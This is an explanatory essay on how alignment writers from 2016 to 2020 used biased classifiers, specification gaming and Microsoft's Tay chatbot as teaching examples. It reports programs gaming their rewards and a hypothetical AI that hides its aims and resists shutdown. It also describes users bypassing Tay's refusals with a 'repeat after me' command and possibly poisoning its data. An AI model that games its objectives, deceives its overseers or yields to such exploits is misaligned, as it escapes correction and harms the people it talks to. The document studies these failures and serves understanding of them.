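# Biased Algorithms and the Tay Chatbot as Teaching Examples in Popular Writing on AI Alignment, 2016–2020

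## Why writers on AI alignment needed everyday examples

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to do what its designers or users want. This is difficult because engineers rarely write out the system's behaviour step by step. Instead, they give a learning program an objective, such as a score to raise, an error rate to lower or a set of examples to imitate, and the program adjusts itself until it does well by that measure. The system can meet this objective and still produce a result nobody wanted, which is called a specification failure.

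Between about 2016 and 2020, books, talks and explainers on alignment often introduced the idea through a few failures that had already made the news. In 2015 Google Photos, which labels users' pictures automatically, tagged photographs of Black people as gorillas. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. In 2018 Reuters reported that an experimental Amazon tool for rating résumés had learned to mark down those containing the word "women's".

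Incidents like these are present harm, meaning injury or unfair treatment caused by AI systems already in use. Many writers who cited them also had catastrophic risk in mind, the possibility that advanced AI causes death or loss of human control on a very large scale. They linked the two with a continuity argument, the claim that present failures and feared future ones have the same cause, so that the first illustrate the second. This leaves open whether readers learned from the examples what a specification failure is, and whether the examples made present harm and catastrophic risk harder to tell apart.

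### What people want, what they build, what they get

The most useful vocabulary for analysing such incidents comes from *Building safe artificial intelligence*, a 2018 blog post by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. The post distinguished three senses of a system's specification. By November of that year the terms had appeared on a mailing list on system safety, where Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, credited DeepMind's blog with "ideal" and "revealed" and added that the mismatch they describe also occurs outside machine learning, and even outside software.

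The ideal specification is a full description of the behaviour people want from a system, and it is usually not written down. The design specification is what people build into the system. The revealed specification is what the system is doing, as inferred from its behaviour once it runs.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) used the example of a robot moving a mug to show policymakers how a designer's formula can differ from the designer's goal. Ideally, the robot moves the mug to the right place within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The designer has to express this goal as a formula, which might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and take points off for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. This formula has no term for the condition of the mug, so the robot would earn full marks even if it cracked the mug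 by setting it down too hard, as long as it met the other requirements. The revealed specification, meaning the goal implied by the robot's behaviour, would then be something like "get the mug there, in whatever state", because the formula left out part of what the designer wanted.

Rudner and Toner give several reasons why this keeps happening. Some environments and goals are too complicated to capture in a simple equation. Some goals take a long series of decisions to reach, which makes them hard to learn even when they are easy to state. A system may also meet situations its designer never imagined, especially when it runs at a scale outside human experience. The designer almost always writes a proxy, a simpler stand-in for the real aim. This is true even where machine learning works well. An image classifier's formal goal is to mislabel as few pictures as possible in its training set,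 which engineers accept as a proxy for labelling any picture correctly.

Some specification failures look like cheating. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that meets the literal objective without the intended outcome, and compare it to a student who copies homework to get the right answers. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts a standard example from 2016, when OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing video game. They rewarded it for points, assuming that it would get a high score by finishing the course quickly. Instead, the program drove in tight circles, repeatedly collecting the same power-ups, crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire. But a specification failure need not involve a loophole, since a program that faithfully imitates bad examples is also doing the task its builders gave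 it.

That last case raises the question of what counts as the design specification. The term can mean only the formula, or it can cover everything that determines what a learning system aims at: the objective, the training labels and data, and any rules that engineers add afterwards. The broader meaning suits systems that learn from examples, because the examples largely determine their aim. Rudner and Toner use it when they suggest that Amazon's tool could count as misspecified, since its aim came from the résumés of people the company had already hired. Not everyone defines the term this broadly, so whether a biased classifier counts as a specification failure depends on the writer's definition.

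### Specification and robustness

DeepMind's 2018 scheme also separates specification from robustness, which means safe behaviour under unexpected or hostile input. *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adopted the scheme. It described specification as defining the system's purpose, robustness as designing the system to withstand disturbances, and a third category, assurance, as monitoring and controlling the system before and during operation. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Rudner and Toner's brief, describes robustness as a guarantee that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings.

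If the designer of the mug robot had included a heavy penalty for breakage, and the robot still dropped mugs the first time it encountered a wet floor, the fault would lie in how the robot handled unfamiliar conditions rather than in what it was asked to do.

A year before the blog post, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind had defined the distinction precisely in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Their test worlds are grids of at most ten by ten squares, on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time and learns by trial and error to collect reward. Each world has a reward function, R, which the agent observes, and a performance function, R*, which measures what the researchers want and is never shown to the agent. If the two functions are identical, any failure is a robustness problem, but if they differ, the world poses a specification problem.

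In one of these worlds, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses 1 point for every step. A box blocks the way. The short route pushes the box where the agent can never retrieve it, while a longer route leaves it movable. R doesn't depend on where the box ends up, but R* subtracts 5 points if it ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. An agent that pushes the box into a corner therefore gains a point on R for every step it saves, but loses 10 points on R*, which it cannot see. Leike and colleagues tested two then-recent learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both got good at raising R, but both did poorly on R* in the specification worlds.

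Leike and colleagues conceded that the test is unfair, since the agent is scored on a rule it was never shown, but replied that safety-critical situations in real life are likely to be unfair in the same way. They also noted that outside the laboratory the hidden performance function, R*, exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for. This makes news stories harder to analyse than gridworlds, where one can open the file and compare R* with R, the reward the agent receives. After a public failure, somebody has to reconstruct what the company wanted, and the company itself may not have been clear about it.

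Bad behaviour alone therefore doesn't show what went wrong. DeepMind (2022) described a further possibility, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal even though its training specification was correct. The term "misspecification" is also used loosely. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* applies it to any gap between the revealed and the ideal specification, which would include the robot on the wet floor. The stricter test is more informative. It involves comparing what people wanted with what they built in, then checking whether they had prepared for that kind of input. A chatbot that strangers are deliberately trying to corrupt may fail both parts of this test.

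### Two books and a gap between them

A writer who wanted to explain all this to the public in 2016 had two obvious books to start from, and neither quite served.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. It became the best-known case for concern about advanced AI, but it relied on thought experiments about machines that did not exist. The most famous, which Quanta Magazine dates to 2003, imagines a superintelligent robot that has the harmless-looking goal of making paper clips and ends up turning the whole world into a paper clip factory. The scenario explains specification failure very clearly, because the machine pursues a single goal to the letter, but it is very weak evidence for anyone who doubts that such a machine will ever exist. Quanta's article, written for a general audience in January 2020, acknowledged that readers could dismiss the scenario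 as academic, then turned immediately to YouTube's recommendation algorithm as a sign that misaligned AI had arrived earlier than expected.

Many researchers dismissed concerns about long-term AI. In *Transcript*, the introduction to a recorded conversation for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, Conn (2016) described watching all four White House symposia on AI that summer. Many speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But Conn noticed that when the symposium speakers discussed their own research, they kept raising control, transparency and bias, which she considered issues for advanced systems too.

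Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) had the opposite strengths. O'Neil documented harm from fairly simple algorithms that institutions were already using, so no reader could call it science fiction. But simple algorithms don't illustrate the dangers of very capable ones well, and a reader could finish the book convinced that institutions should stop trusting bad formulas but with no particular view about superintelligence. In an interview on episode *#92* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), the author Brian Christian later described the two books as fire alarms for two different communities.

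Researchers had noticed the same gap and tried to fill it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published that June, that AI accidents could be discussed productively without superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They defined an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by where the process had gone wrong. The designer may have written the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it impractical to check often, so that the system has to guess from a few samples. Or the objective may be right and the system may still act badly, because its training data were thin or poorly chosen or because it did harm while still learning. Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very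 hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post announcing the paper.

The paper's running example, however, was a fictional office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it, or switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess. These examples are clear, but no reader had ever owned such a robot. The gridworlds and the racing boat, which followed over the next eighteen months, involved real software but harmed no one. Olah described the paper's five problems as minor issues today that would matter for future systems. That description is reasonable for a researcher choosing what to work on, but it gives a general reader little reason to care.

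Newspapers had the everyday examples that the research papers lacked. In the conversation that Conn introduced, two months after *Concrete Problems* appeared, Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked Dario Amodei how he had come to care about safety. Amodei talked about speech recognisers that failed on accented speakers, and then about Google Photos, rather than the cleaning robot. He said he had read Bostrom and found him thought-provoking, but wanted a middle ground, closer to the systems that people were building or would build within a few years. Baum called the Google Photos incident "kind of a classic example", barely a year after it happened.

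The incident did not fit the paper's scheme as neatly as that suggests. Amodei attributed it to both a problem with the classifier and a problem with the training data. In the paper's scheme, that points to a system with an acceptable objective and poor data, rather than one with the wrong objective, as in the cleaning robot and paper clip factory examples. Amodei and colleagues had also set fairness aside in their introduction, as important work on a different class of problem. They had written that systems which only output a recommendation to a human user usually have limited potential to cause harm, compared with machines that act on the world directly. Photo labels and résumé ratings are roughly that kind of output.

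Within three years the boundary had moved. The 2019 workshop listed fairness under specification, next to reward hacking, and named hiring as one area where a system could pick up prejudice from its data. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the 2016 definitions to real cases to examine what the original framework had paid too little attention to. A popular author who used a biased classifier to explain alignment in 2016 was therefore either ahead of how technical researchers classified the problem or at odds with it, depending on how much one thinks belongs in a specification.

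## Where the examples appear in the books, talks and explainers

Of eight popular works on alignment published between 2016 and 2020, only one starts its case with biased algorithms, and none starts with Tay. This is surprising given how much news coverage Tay, the Google Photos error and Amazon's résumé tool received.

Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (October 2020) treats bias quite differently from three other books of those years. The physicist Max Tegmark surveyed possible futures with AI in *Life 3.0* (2017), which the journalist Dan Falk summarized in Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia* (2017). Marcus and Davis, in *Rebooting AI* (2019), asked how engineers could build AI that people can trust. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risks, those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.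 One reader copied its thirteen pages on AI into a post called *The best way so far to explain AI risk*.

The shorter works include talks, a paper and a news explainer. Yudkowsky (2016) explained the subject to students in *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford University six weeks after Tay's day on Twitter. That October, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) published a timeline of AI failures in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*. The news site Vox ran a long explainer by the journalist Kelsey Piper (2018), *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*. The AI researcher Janelle Shane treated the subject mostly with humor in her 2019 TED talk, *The Danger of AI is Weirder Than You Think*.

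| Work | Where bias or an incident comes in | Moral drawn | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, May 2016 | Not in the main argument, which relies on Asimov's robots and a Disney cartoon | A harmless-looking goal can go badly wrong in a capable machine | The subject throughout |
| Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, October 2016 | Racist chatbots in the introduction, then three incidents in a dated list | Failures will grow more frequent and more serious | Extrapolated from the list |
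| Tegmark, 2017 (from Undark) | Biased reoffending software, in a chapter on the near term | Machines absorb prejudice, and nobody can explain their decisions | In the second half, with other examples |
| Piper, December 2018 | Biased reoffending predictions, under the first of nine questions | Systems do what people tell them, which isn't what people want | Before and after the example |
| Shane, 2019 | Amazon's tool, near the end | AI does exactly what people ask | Raised as a film cliché and dismissed |
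| Ord, 2020 | One phrase about discrimination | A serious concern, but one for another book | The subject throughout |
| Christian, October 2020 | In the introduction and first part | Systems reproduce what is in their data | Reached gradually, through reward-seeking programs |

*Rebooting AI* fits the table badly because its bias example, which appears by page 34, is a pair of image searches, for "mother and son" and "professor", rather than a famous scandal. Any reader could repeat this small check. Marcus and Davis did so in August 2019 and posted the count on the book's web page. Of the top 100 pictures for "mother and son", 69 showed white people and 26 showed people who were non-white or mixed race.

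### Christian's route from biased words to reward

According to SuperSummary's study guide to *The Alignment Problem*, even Christian begins with another subject. His prologue is about Walter Pitts, a runaway teenager who went on to help invent the neural network. The biased algorithms come next, in the introduction.

Word2vec, which Google released in 2013, turns each word into a list of numbers based on how people use it in a large body of text, so that "Beijing" relates to "China" as "Moscow" does to "Russia". In 2015 Tolga Bolukbasi and Adam Kalai, two researchers at Microsoft, found that subtracting "man" from "doctor" and adding "woman" gave "nurse".

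COMPAS is a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. According to The New Atlantis' *Algorithmic Injustice*, a company called Northpointe first developed it in 1998, and judges often use such scores when deciding on jail, sentencing or parole. In 2016 ProPublica journalists examined COMPAS scores in Florida and reported that they were skewed against Black defendants.

Accounts of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* differ on where the Google Photos example appears. Kirkus Reviews places the gorilla label between word associations and sentencing, whereas SuperSummary has COMPAS directly after word2vec. Both are probably right, because Christian returns to COMPAS at the end of the book's first part, according to *The Alignment Problem, by Brian Christian*, a summary on Pedro Doria's wiki.

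Chestnut (2024), reviewing the book in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that word2vec's only task was to represent words according to their use in the training text. It did this successfully. The text associated nursing with women, so the numbers word2vec produced did too. This becomes a problem when somebody uses those numbers to build a recruiting program, since few employers want to rank applicants by word associations from old text. If the training text counts as part of the design specification, this is a straightforward specification failure.

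COMPAS is harder to fit into that pattern, because people disagree about what they want from it. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A score flags 50 people in the first group, 30 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 12 of them correctly. Flagged people in both groups then have a 60% chance of reoffending. But the score has also wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 people in the first group who would not have reoffended (40%), compared with 8 of 80 in the second (10%). Evening out those error rates would generally mean that flagged people in the two groups no longer had the same chance of reoffending.

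Northpointe defended COMPAS on the ground that its scores meant the same for Black and white defendants, while ProPublica objected that the two groups were wrongly flagged at different rates. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that such definitions of fairness conflict whenever the groups' underlying rates differ, and Christian ends the first part of his book with her theorem. He also presents the case for COMPAS. A commenter on *Book Review*, a post about the book on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, was also reviewing the book and had taken many notes on the absence of this case before finding that Christian went on to make it. Including it makes the book fairer but complicates the example, because if there is no agreement on how a risk score should behave, there is no single ideal specification for COMPAS to have missed.

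Christian pointed to a different fault in CITRIS's *Brian Christian on the Challenges of Integrating Human Values into AI Systems*, an interview from around the book's release. A court knows about every defendant who fails to appear, but the police never learn about most nonviolent crimes. A model meant to predict nonviolent offending is therefore trained on what the police recorded, which is only a proxy. This fault is much closer to the gap between goal and measure that alignment writers describe.

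About a third of the way through the book, in a part called "Agency", Christian turns from systems that label and predict to systems that act. As he explained to Wiblin and Harris in 2021, a classifier is corrected after every example, while a reinforcement learning program gets a reward that may arrive only after a long chain of decisions. Each decision also changes what the program sees next. The program then has to work out which of its many decisions earned the reward.

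Designers often add smaller rewards along the way to help a program learn, but these are easy to get wrong. In one of Christian's favourite cases, Danish researchers in the 1990s wanted a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. If they had rewarded only arrival, the program would have learned nothing until it got there by luck, so they also gave it points for progress towards the goal. But they did not deduct any for riding in the opposite direction. The program learned to ride in circles as fast as it could, because it earned points on half of every lap.

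The circling bicycle and word2vec both did well by the measure their builders had chosen. But word2vec took its bias from the text and had no way of finding more, while the bicycle program found a loop that its designers had overlooked and stayed in it. The ability to find such loops is what worries people about far more capable machines, so the move to "Agency" matters to the book's argument. Readsome's *The Alignment Problem* describes how Christian uses the boat race for the same purpose. The last part, "Normativity", covers possible remedies: programs that imitate people, infer what they want, or stay unsure about it.

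The blurb on Christian's website makes this transition much more quickly. It names "ethical and potentially existential risks" in a single phrase, then lists biased résumé screening, bail and parole decisions, mortgages, medical tests and self-driving cars, with no example specific to existential risk.

### Christian's hunch

Christian deliberately covered fairness and safety in one book. He told Wiblin and Harris that he began working on it full-time in the summer and autumn of 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and ProPublica's report on COMPAS had both come out that summer, and he saw two research communities colliding. His hunch was that technical AI safety and work on fairness, accountability and transparency were part of the same project of getting machine-learning systems to do what people want. On this view, a parole formula with six parameters and a language model with a hundred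 billion parameters pose versions of the same problem.

About half the people Christian talked to agreed with him, and half disagreed. Dario Amodei agreed early on and told him that the technical connection between the two was underappreciated. Christian thinks the idea has aged well, and that more people have come round to it than have turned against it. His impression may be right, but it comes from his own conversations, and by then he had a book that depended on the idea.

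He also planned the book partly as a crash course, because he felt that much of the public discussion of AI went on without anyone explaining how machine learning works. This is a second, more practical explanation for why bias comes early in the book. A system that learns from labelled examples is simpler than one that learns from delayed rewards, so a teacher would naturally start with it.

When Christian spoke to CITRIS about remedies, he proposed models that detect unfamiliar input and then refuse to act or hand over to a person. He said this might have stopped Google Photos from guessing at a caption, and might have saved Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber killed in 2018 as she walked a bicycle across the road. The car had failed to classify her consistently as a pedestrian or a cyclist. Christian filed this remedy under robustness. His account therefore links fairness and safety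 sometimes through how a system handles unfamiliar input and sometimes through what its builders asked for.

### One moral, with and without the catastrophe

Piper's explainer appeared on 21 December 2018, almost two years before Christian's book, and has the opposite order. It opens with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk on the danger of AI, and the claim that advanced systems could end all life on earth if deployed carelessly. Bias appears under the first of its nine questions, "What is AI?" Piper writes that a computer trained to predict which convicted felons will reoffend learns from the data of a justice system biased against black people and people on low incomes, so its predictions will probably be biased too. She pairs this example with websites that are good for revenue because they are addictive.

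She then cites Rosie Campbell of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, who argued that such cases are, "writ small", experts' big worry about general AI. The phrase appears in Piper's paraphrase, so it may be Piper's and not Campbell's. On this argument, today's trouble comes from a gap between what people tell a system to do and what they want it to do, not from machines that turn on people or want revenge. The harm is limited for now only because the systems are limited. CHAI (2018) announced the article the same day under the heading *CHAI Influences Vox Article*, and noted that it also quoted the centre's founder, Stuart Russell. Russell used the Google Photos error in his own book a year later.

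In her next paragraph, though, Piper illustrates the gap with a different example, a program that should learn to play a video game well but hacks the scoring system when it gets the chance. By the third question, "How exactly could it wipe us out?", Piper no longer mentions bias. She turns to a list of specification gaming cases collected by Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind. In one, researchers trained simulated creatures to jump by measuring how high their feet rose, and got tall poles that did flips. In another, a program found a bug in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* that made a key reappear, and used it to raise its score. Piper then presents an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that nearly any goal-driven system will try to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

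So the biased prediction plays a small part in the article. It is there to show that the problem already exists, and the game-playing programs then show how a machine might pursue a goal in a way nobody foresaw. EA Handbook (2020), in *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, linked to the article near the start of its readings on AI risk. The handbook introduces newcomers to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In 2025 its readers were still commenting that they couldn't get past Vox's subscription page.

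Shane drew nearly the same moral but left out the catastrophe. She began with an algorithm that she and a group of middle-school coders had given more than 1,600 existing ice cream flavours. It came up with Pumpkin Trash Break and Strawberry Cream Disease, and she asked whether the AI was trying to kill them or doing what they had asked. Real AI, she said, has about the computing power of an earthworm, or at most a honeybee. In her view, the danger is that it will do exactly what we ask, rather than stop obeying us as machines do in films.

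Most of Shane's examples were harmless. A program that had to get a robot from A to B built a tower and let it fall over onto B. An image classifier learned to recognise a fish called a tench by the fingers holding it, since people tend to photograph the fish as a trophy. She then turned to more serious cases, starting with a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's autopilot. Next came Amazon's résumé tool, which she explained in a few sentences as a machine copying past hiring, and recommendation algorithms that spread conspiracy theories because such content attracts clicks. Her audience could accept all these examples and conclude that AI is dangerous because it is stupid, while Piper's readers had learned that the same mismatch gets worse as AI gets cleverer.

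### Books and talks that kept them apart

According to Undark, Tegmark discusses biased software in his chapter on near-term problems, which also covers autonomous weapons and jobs. He imagines "robojudges" that would be faster and fairer than human judges, then admits that software for predicting reoffending had turned out to be biased against African Americans. He is more interested, though, in the problem that a defendant deserves a better explanation than that a system learned from lots of data. Aligned goals come up in the second half of the book, and on Undark's account he illustrates the idea with Bostrom's paper clip machine, not with biased software.

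Ord explicitly separated existential risk from other concerns about AI. In the pages reproduced in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, he lists entrenched discrimination, mass unemployment, oppressive surveillance and breaches of the norms of war as serious concerns. He says each could fill a chapter or a book, but his own book is about risks to humanity's existence. He kept the same list in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, his adaptation of the passage for the magazine Nautilus. To explain how a system's goals go astray, he uses programs that get a reward for scoring in Atari games or joining Lego bricks. He argues that human values are too complex to write into a reward by hand and that researchers cannot yet infer them fully from behaviour, so any near-term attempt to capture them would leave out something important.

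Yudkowsky's examples are even further from the news. In *AI Alignment*, an abridged transcript from MIRI, the research institute he founded, he starts with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and moves on to the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where an enchanted broom fills a cauldron. He writes the broom's goal as a formula that equals 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The formula has no penalty for flooding the workshop or killing someone, which a person would mind very much. A machine can also never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, so adding one more bucket always raises its expected score slightly. Yudkowsky concedes that arguing from a cartoon is a fallacy, but he still thinks the outcome is plausible.

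Yudkowsky's longer story is about a machine that programmers build to maximise smiles. At first it makes people smile by making them happy. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving them heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for drugs. It then thinks of altering people's brains to the same effect, realises that the programmers would object, and behaves reassuringly until they can no longer stop it. Yudkowsky said that this kind of strategic concealment was far beyond the AI of 2016. If a weak system's good behaviour is such poor evidence of how a strong one will behave, a chatbot's bad behaviour isn't obviously good evidence either, which may be why he didn't find Tay useful as an example.

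### Failures on a timeline

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and "M. S. Spellchecker" list sixteen varied failures from 1959 to 2016. (Spellchecker, who has a Microsoft address, appears to be a joke that credits the word processor's spellchecker as a co-author.) The list includes image software that classified Black people as gorillas, under 2015, and a reoffending predictor that "acted racist" and a Twitter program that became abusive, both under 2016. It also includes a Soviet early-warning system that reported a nuclear attack in 1983, a robot that killed a man, and a Go program that lost a game.

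They conclude from the list that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. Using this rule, they predict that joke-writing software will sometimes not be funny, and that employee-screening software will be systematically biased and therefore hire poor performers. They published the second prediction two years before Reuters reported on Amazon's tool. Because general AI could do everything that narrow systems do, they expect it to fail in all the same ways and in some new ones, possibly including one that threatens humanity's existence. They add that a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery.

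Yampolskiy and Spellchecker use the incidents differently from Piper. Her argument depends on the biased prediction and the feared catastrophe having the same cause. Theirs mostly depends on failures continuing to happen and mattering more as systems become more capable, so their list can include both a lost game of Go and a death. As a result, the list explains very little about alignment. They also claim that it shows an exponential trend. Ten of the sixteen entries are from 2015 and 2016, but companies released far more AI products in those years and journalists wrote far more about them, and the list gives no count of systems in use to compare with the number of failures.

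The incidents themselves did not push writers towards superintelligence either. O’Reilly’s 2016 essay *Learning from Tay* also pairs the chatbot with the Google Photos label, and concludes that what people fear in AI is their own worst selves, not an inhuman intelligence.

Tay is also an odd entry on the timeline because Yampolskiy and Spellchecker say they left out failures due to hacking or other intentional causes. People deliberately made the chatbot abusive, yet it is the timeline's final entry for 2016.

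## Tay: a chatbot that learned from hostile users

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging services, Kik and GroupMe. The company wanted it to entertain 18- to 24-year-olds in the US and to serve as an experiment in "conversational understanding". In the pitch reprinted in Ftrain's *Tay, This Week's It Bot*, Microsoft told users that Tay would get smarter the more they chatted with it.

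Microsoft got the idea for Tay from XiaoIce, an earlier chatbot of its own that some 40 million people were using in China. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the company had wondered whether a similar bot would be as captivating in a "radically different cultural environment". Microsoft's engineers gave Tay a basic command of language using anonymised public data and material from professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019). On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to each person.

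Tay ran for 16 hours. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute, while *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports more than 93,000. Some tweets praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust, called for genocide or insulted Zoë Quinn, a game developer who was already a frequent target of online abuse. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst ones. Just past midnight, Tay signed off with a message about humans needing sleep.

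Lee apologised on 25 March. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He wrote that Tay would return only when the company was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay returned by accident five days later. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Trust*, a University of Texas teaching case, it posted some tweets about drugs, then got stuck in a loop, and Microsoft took it offline again.

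### Echoes and unprompted replies

Many of the worst tweets were copied from users. If a user wrote "repeat after me" and then a sentence, Tay posted the sentence. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to get Tay to make an antisemitic remark. Tay replied that it wasn't one to comment on such issues, but complied when the user gave the "repeat after me" command. So Tay's ordinary replies had at least some protection, which the command bypassed. Tay also had a game in which it circled a face in a picture and added a caption, and users exploited this by sending it a picture of Hitler.

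Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, posted a rough timeline on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of 4chan's /pol/ board, which is known for trolling, started a thread about Tay at 11:00 on launch day. They baited it more or less at random for hours, which amused them but, in Thomas's view, did not corrupt it. At about 16:50 somebody stumbled on the "repeat after me" command, and five minutes later another user posted instructions on the board. If Thomas is right, the discovery of that command contributed more to the scandal than the hours of baiting did.

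Thomas guessed that the command was a scripted rule left over from development, which proper testing would have caught. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* makes the same case, and traces the rule to ALICE, an older open-source chatbot library. Neither had inside evidence, and Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code. He also pointed out that trolls had supplied many of the press screenshots everyone else was using as evidence, and that a screenshot of an offensive tweet might leave out the command that produced it.

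But echoing doesn't explain all of Tay's offensive tweets. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When another user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was "made up". It also produced both a compliment and a transphobic insult about Caitlyn Jenner, and The Verge noted that nobody had told it to repeat either. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) attributed many of the worst tweets to the command, but used the Gervais reply to show that the command wasn't responsible for all of them.

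### What the public doesn't know about how Tay learned

The usual explanation for these replies is that Tay learned them from trolls. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) gives this explanation, with the Gervais reply as its only example. The example is weak because the idea that Hitler invented atheism is an old internet joke, as TheWrap's *Microsoft’s ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Twitter Bot Tay Turns Nazi, Is Shut Down* pointed out. Tay could have learned it from a troll that afternoon, or from the public data before anyone on Twitter talked to it.

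Neff and Nagy describe a mechanism that would allow for either. They write that XiaoIce and Tay could store and search past conversations and use them to rank possible answers. Such a program can reuse a nasty remark just because it is stored and seems to fit the question, which is learning only in a limited sense. However, Neff and Nagy drew on published descriptions of XiaoIce, and they explicitly did not set out to explain Tay's internal workings or why it became antisocial.

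Microsoft has published very little about how Tay learned. In its first statement, the company said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns" and reflected the kinds of interaction people were having with it. Lee's apology doesn't describe the learning method or mention "repeat after me". The Washington Post remarked at the time that Lee never specified what the company had overlooked.

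This silence allowed two incompatible accounts. Thomas at first wrote that sentences Tay echoed had entered its language system and resurfaced in later conversations. He then looked for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim in an update. By contrast, MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, states in its case record that attackers used the command to skew Tay's dataset, and that Tay then repeated abusive language to innocent users without prompting. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces this record.

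An early form of MITRE's version, preserved on a *Case Studies Page*, gives Lee's apology as its source, but Lee wrote nothing about poisoned training data. However, Microsoft announced in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) that it had helped create the catalogue, and Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reports that the company drew on its experience with Tay. MITRE's version may therefore rely on information that Microsoft never published, so "poisoning" could be the right word, though outsiders have no way to check.

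### What safety writers made of it

Writers on AI risk picked up the story within days. Roman Yampolskiy, who later put Tay last on his timeline of AI failures, told TechRepublic that "this was to be expected". He said a system that learns from its users will reflect their behaviour, so people have to teach it explicitly what is inappropriate, as they do with children. He recalled that IBM's Watson had started swearing after learning the Urban Dictionary, and compared an AI that learns from bad examples to a human raised by wolves. In the same article, Louis Rosenberg, the founder of Unanimous AI, compared Tay to a parrot in a seedy bar, which picks up bad words without knowing what they mean.

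Of the two comparisons, the parrot better fits the little that is public about Tay. A child raised by wolves has grown up with the wrong habits and perhaps the wrong values, whereas a parrot has only learned some sounds. Yampolskiy's rule also needs qualifying, because Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan without a comparable incident, as BuzzFeed News pointed out. A bot that reflects its users may behave well if they are friendly, or if they are less free to be unfriendly, which is how New America described XiaoIce's situation.

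Four days after the launch, Scherer (2016) asked in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, who is responsible when a machine learns bad behaviour from the people it interacts with. He observed that most headlines blamed the trolls rather than the designers. He had some sympathy for the designers, because rules of politeness are very hard to program in advance when they depend on the situation, differ between cultures and change over time. Restricting what a system can learn may also stop it from learning good things, and a notice asking people not to send racist tweets would not have deterred anyone.

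Scherer nonetheless thought the law would probably give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption. It may be impossible to tell where a system learned something. Its behaviour may come from thousands of small contributions, none serious enough to make one contributor liable. People may also teach a system something bad by accident, perhaps without knowing it is observing them. The problem mattered little for a chatbot, he wrote, but would be "far more important" for an educational tool or an autonomous weapon.

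Scherer's careful argument doesn't require superintelligence or a machine with a will of its own, but it assumes that Tay went from repeating abuse to producing it unprompted because of what users had taught it. Scherer stated this as fact, although it is the disputed part of the story. His difficulty does not arise for the echoed tweets, because anyone who finds the original exchange can see who supplied the words.

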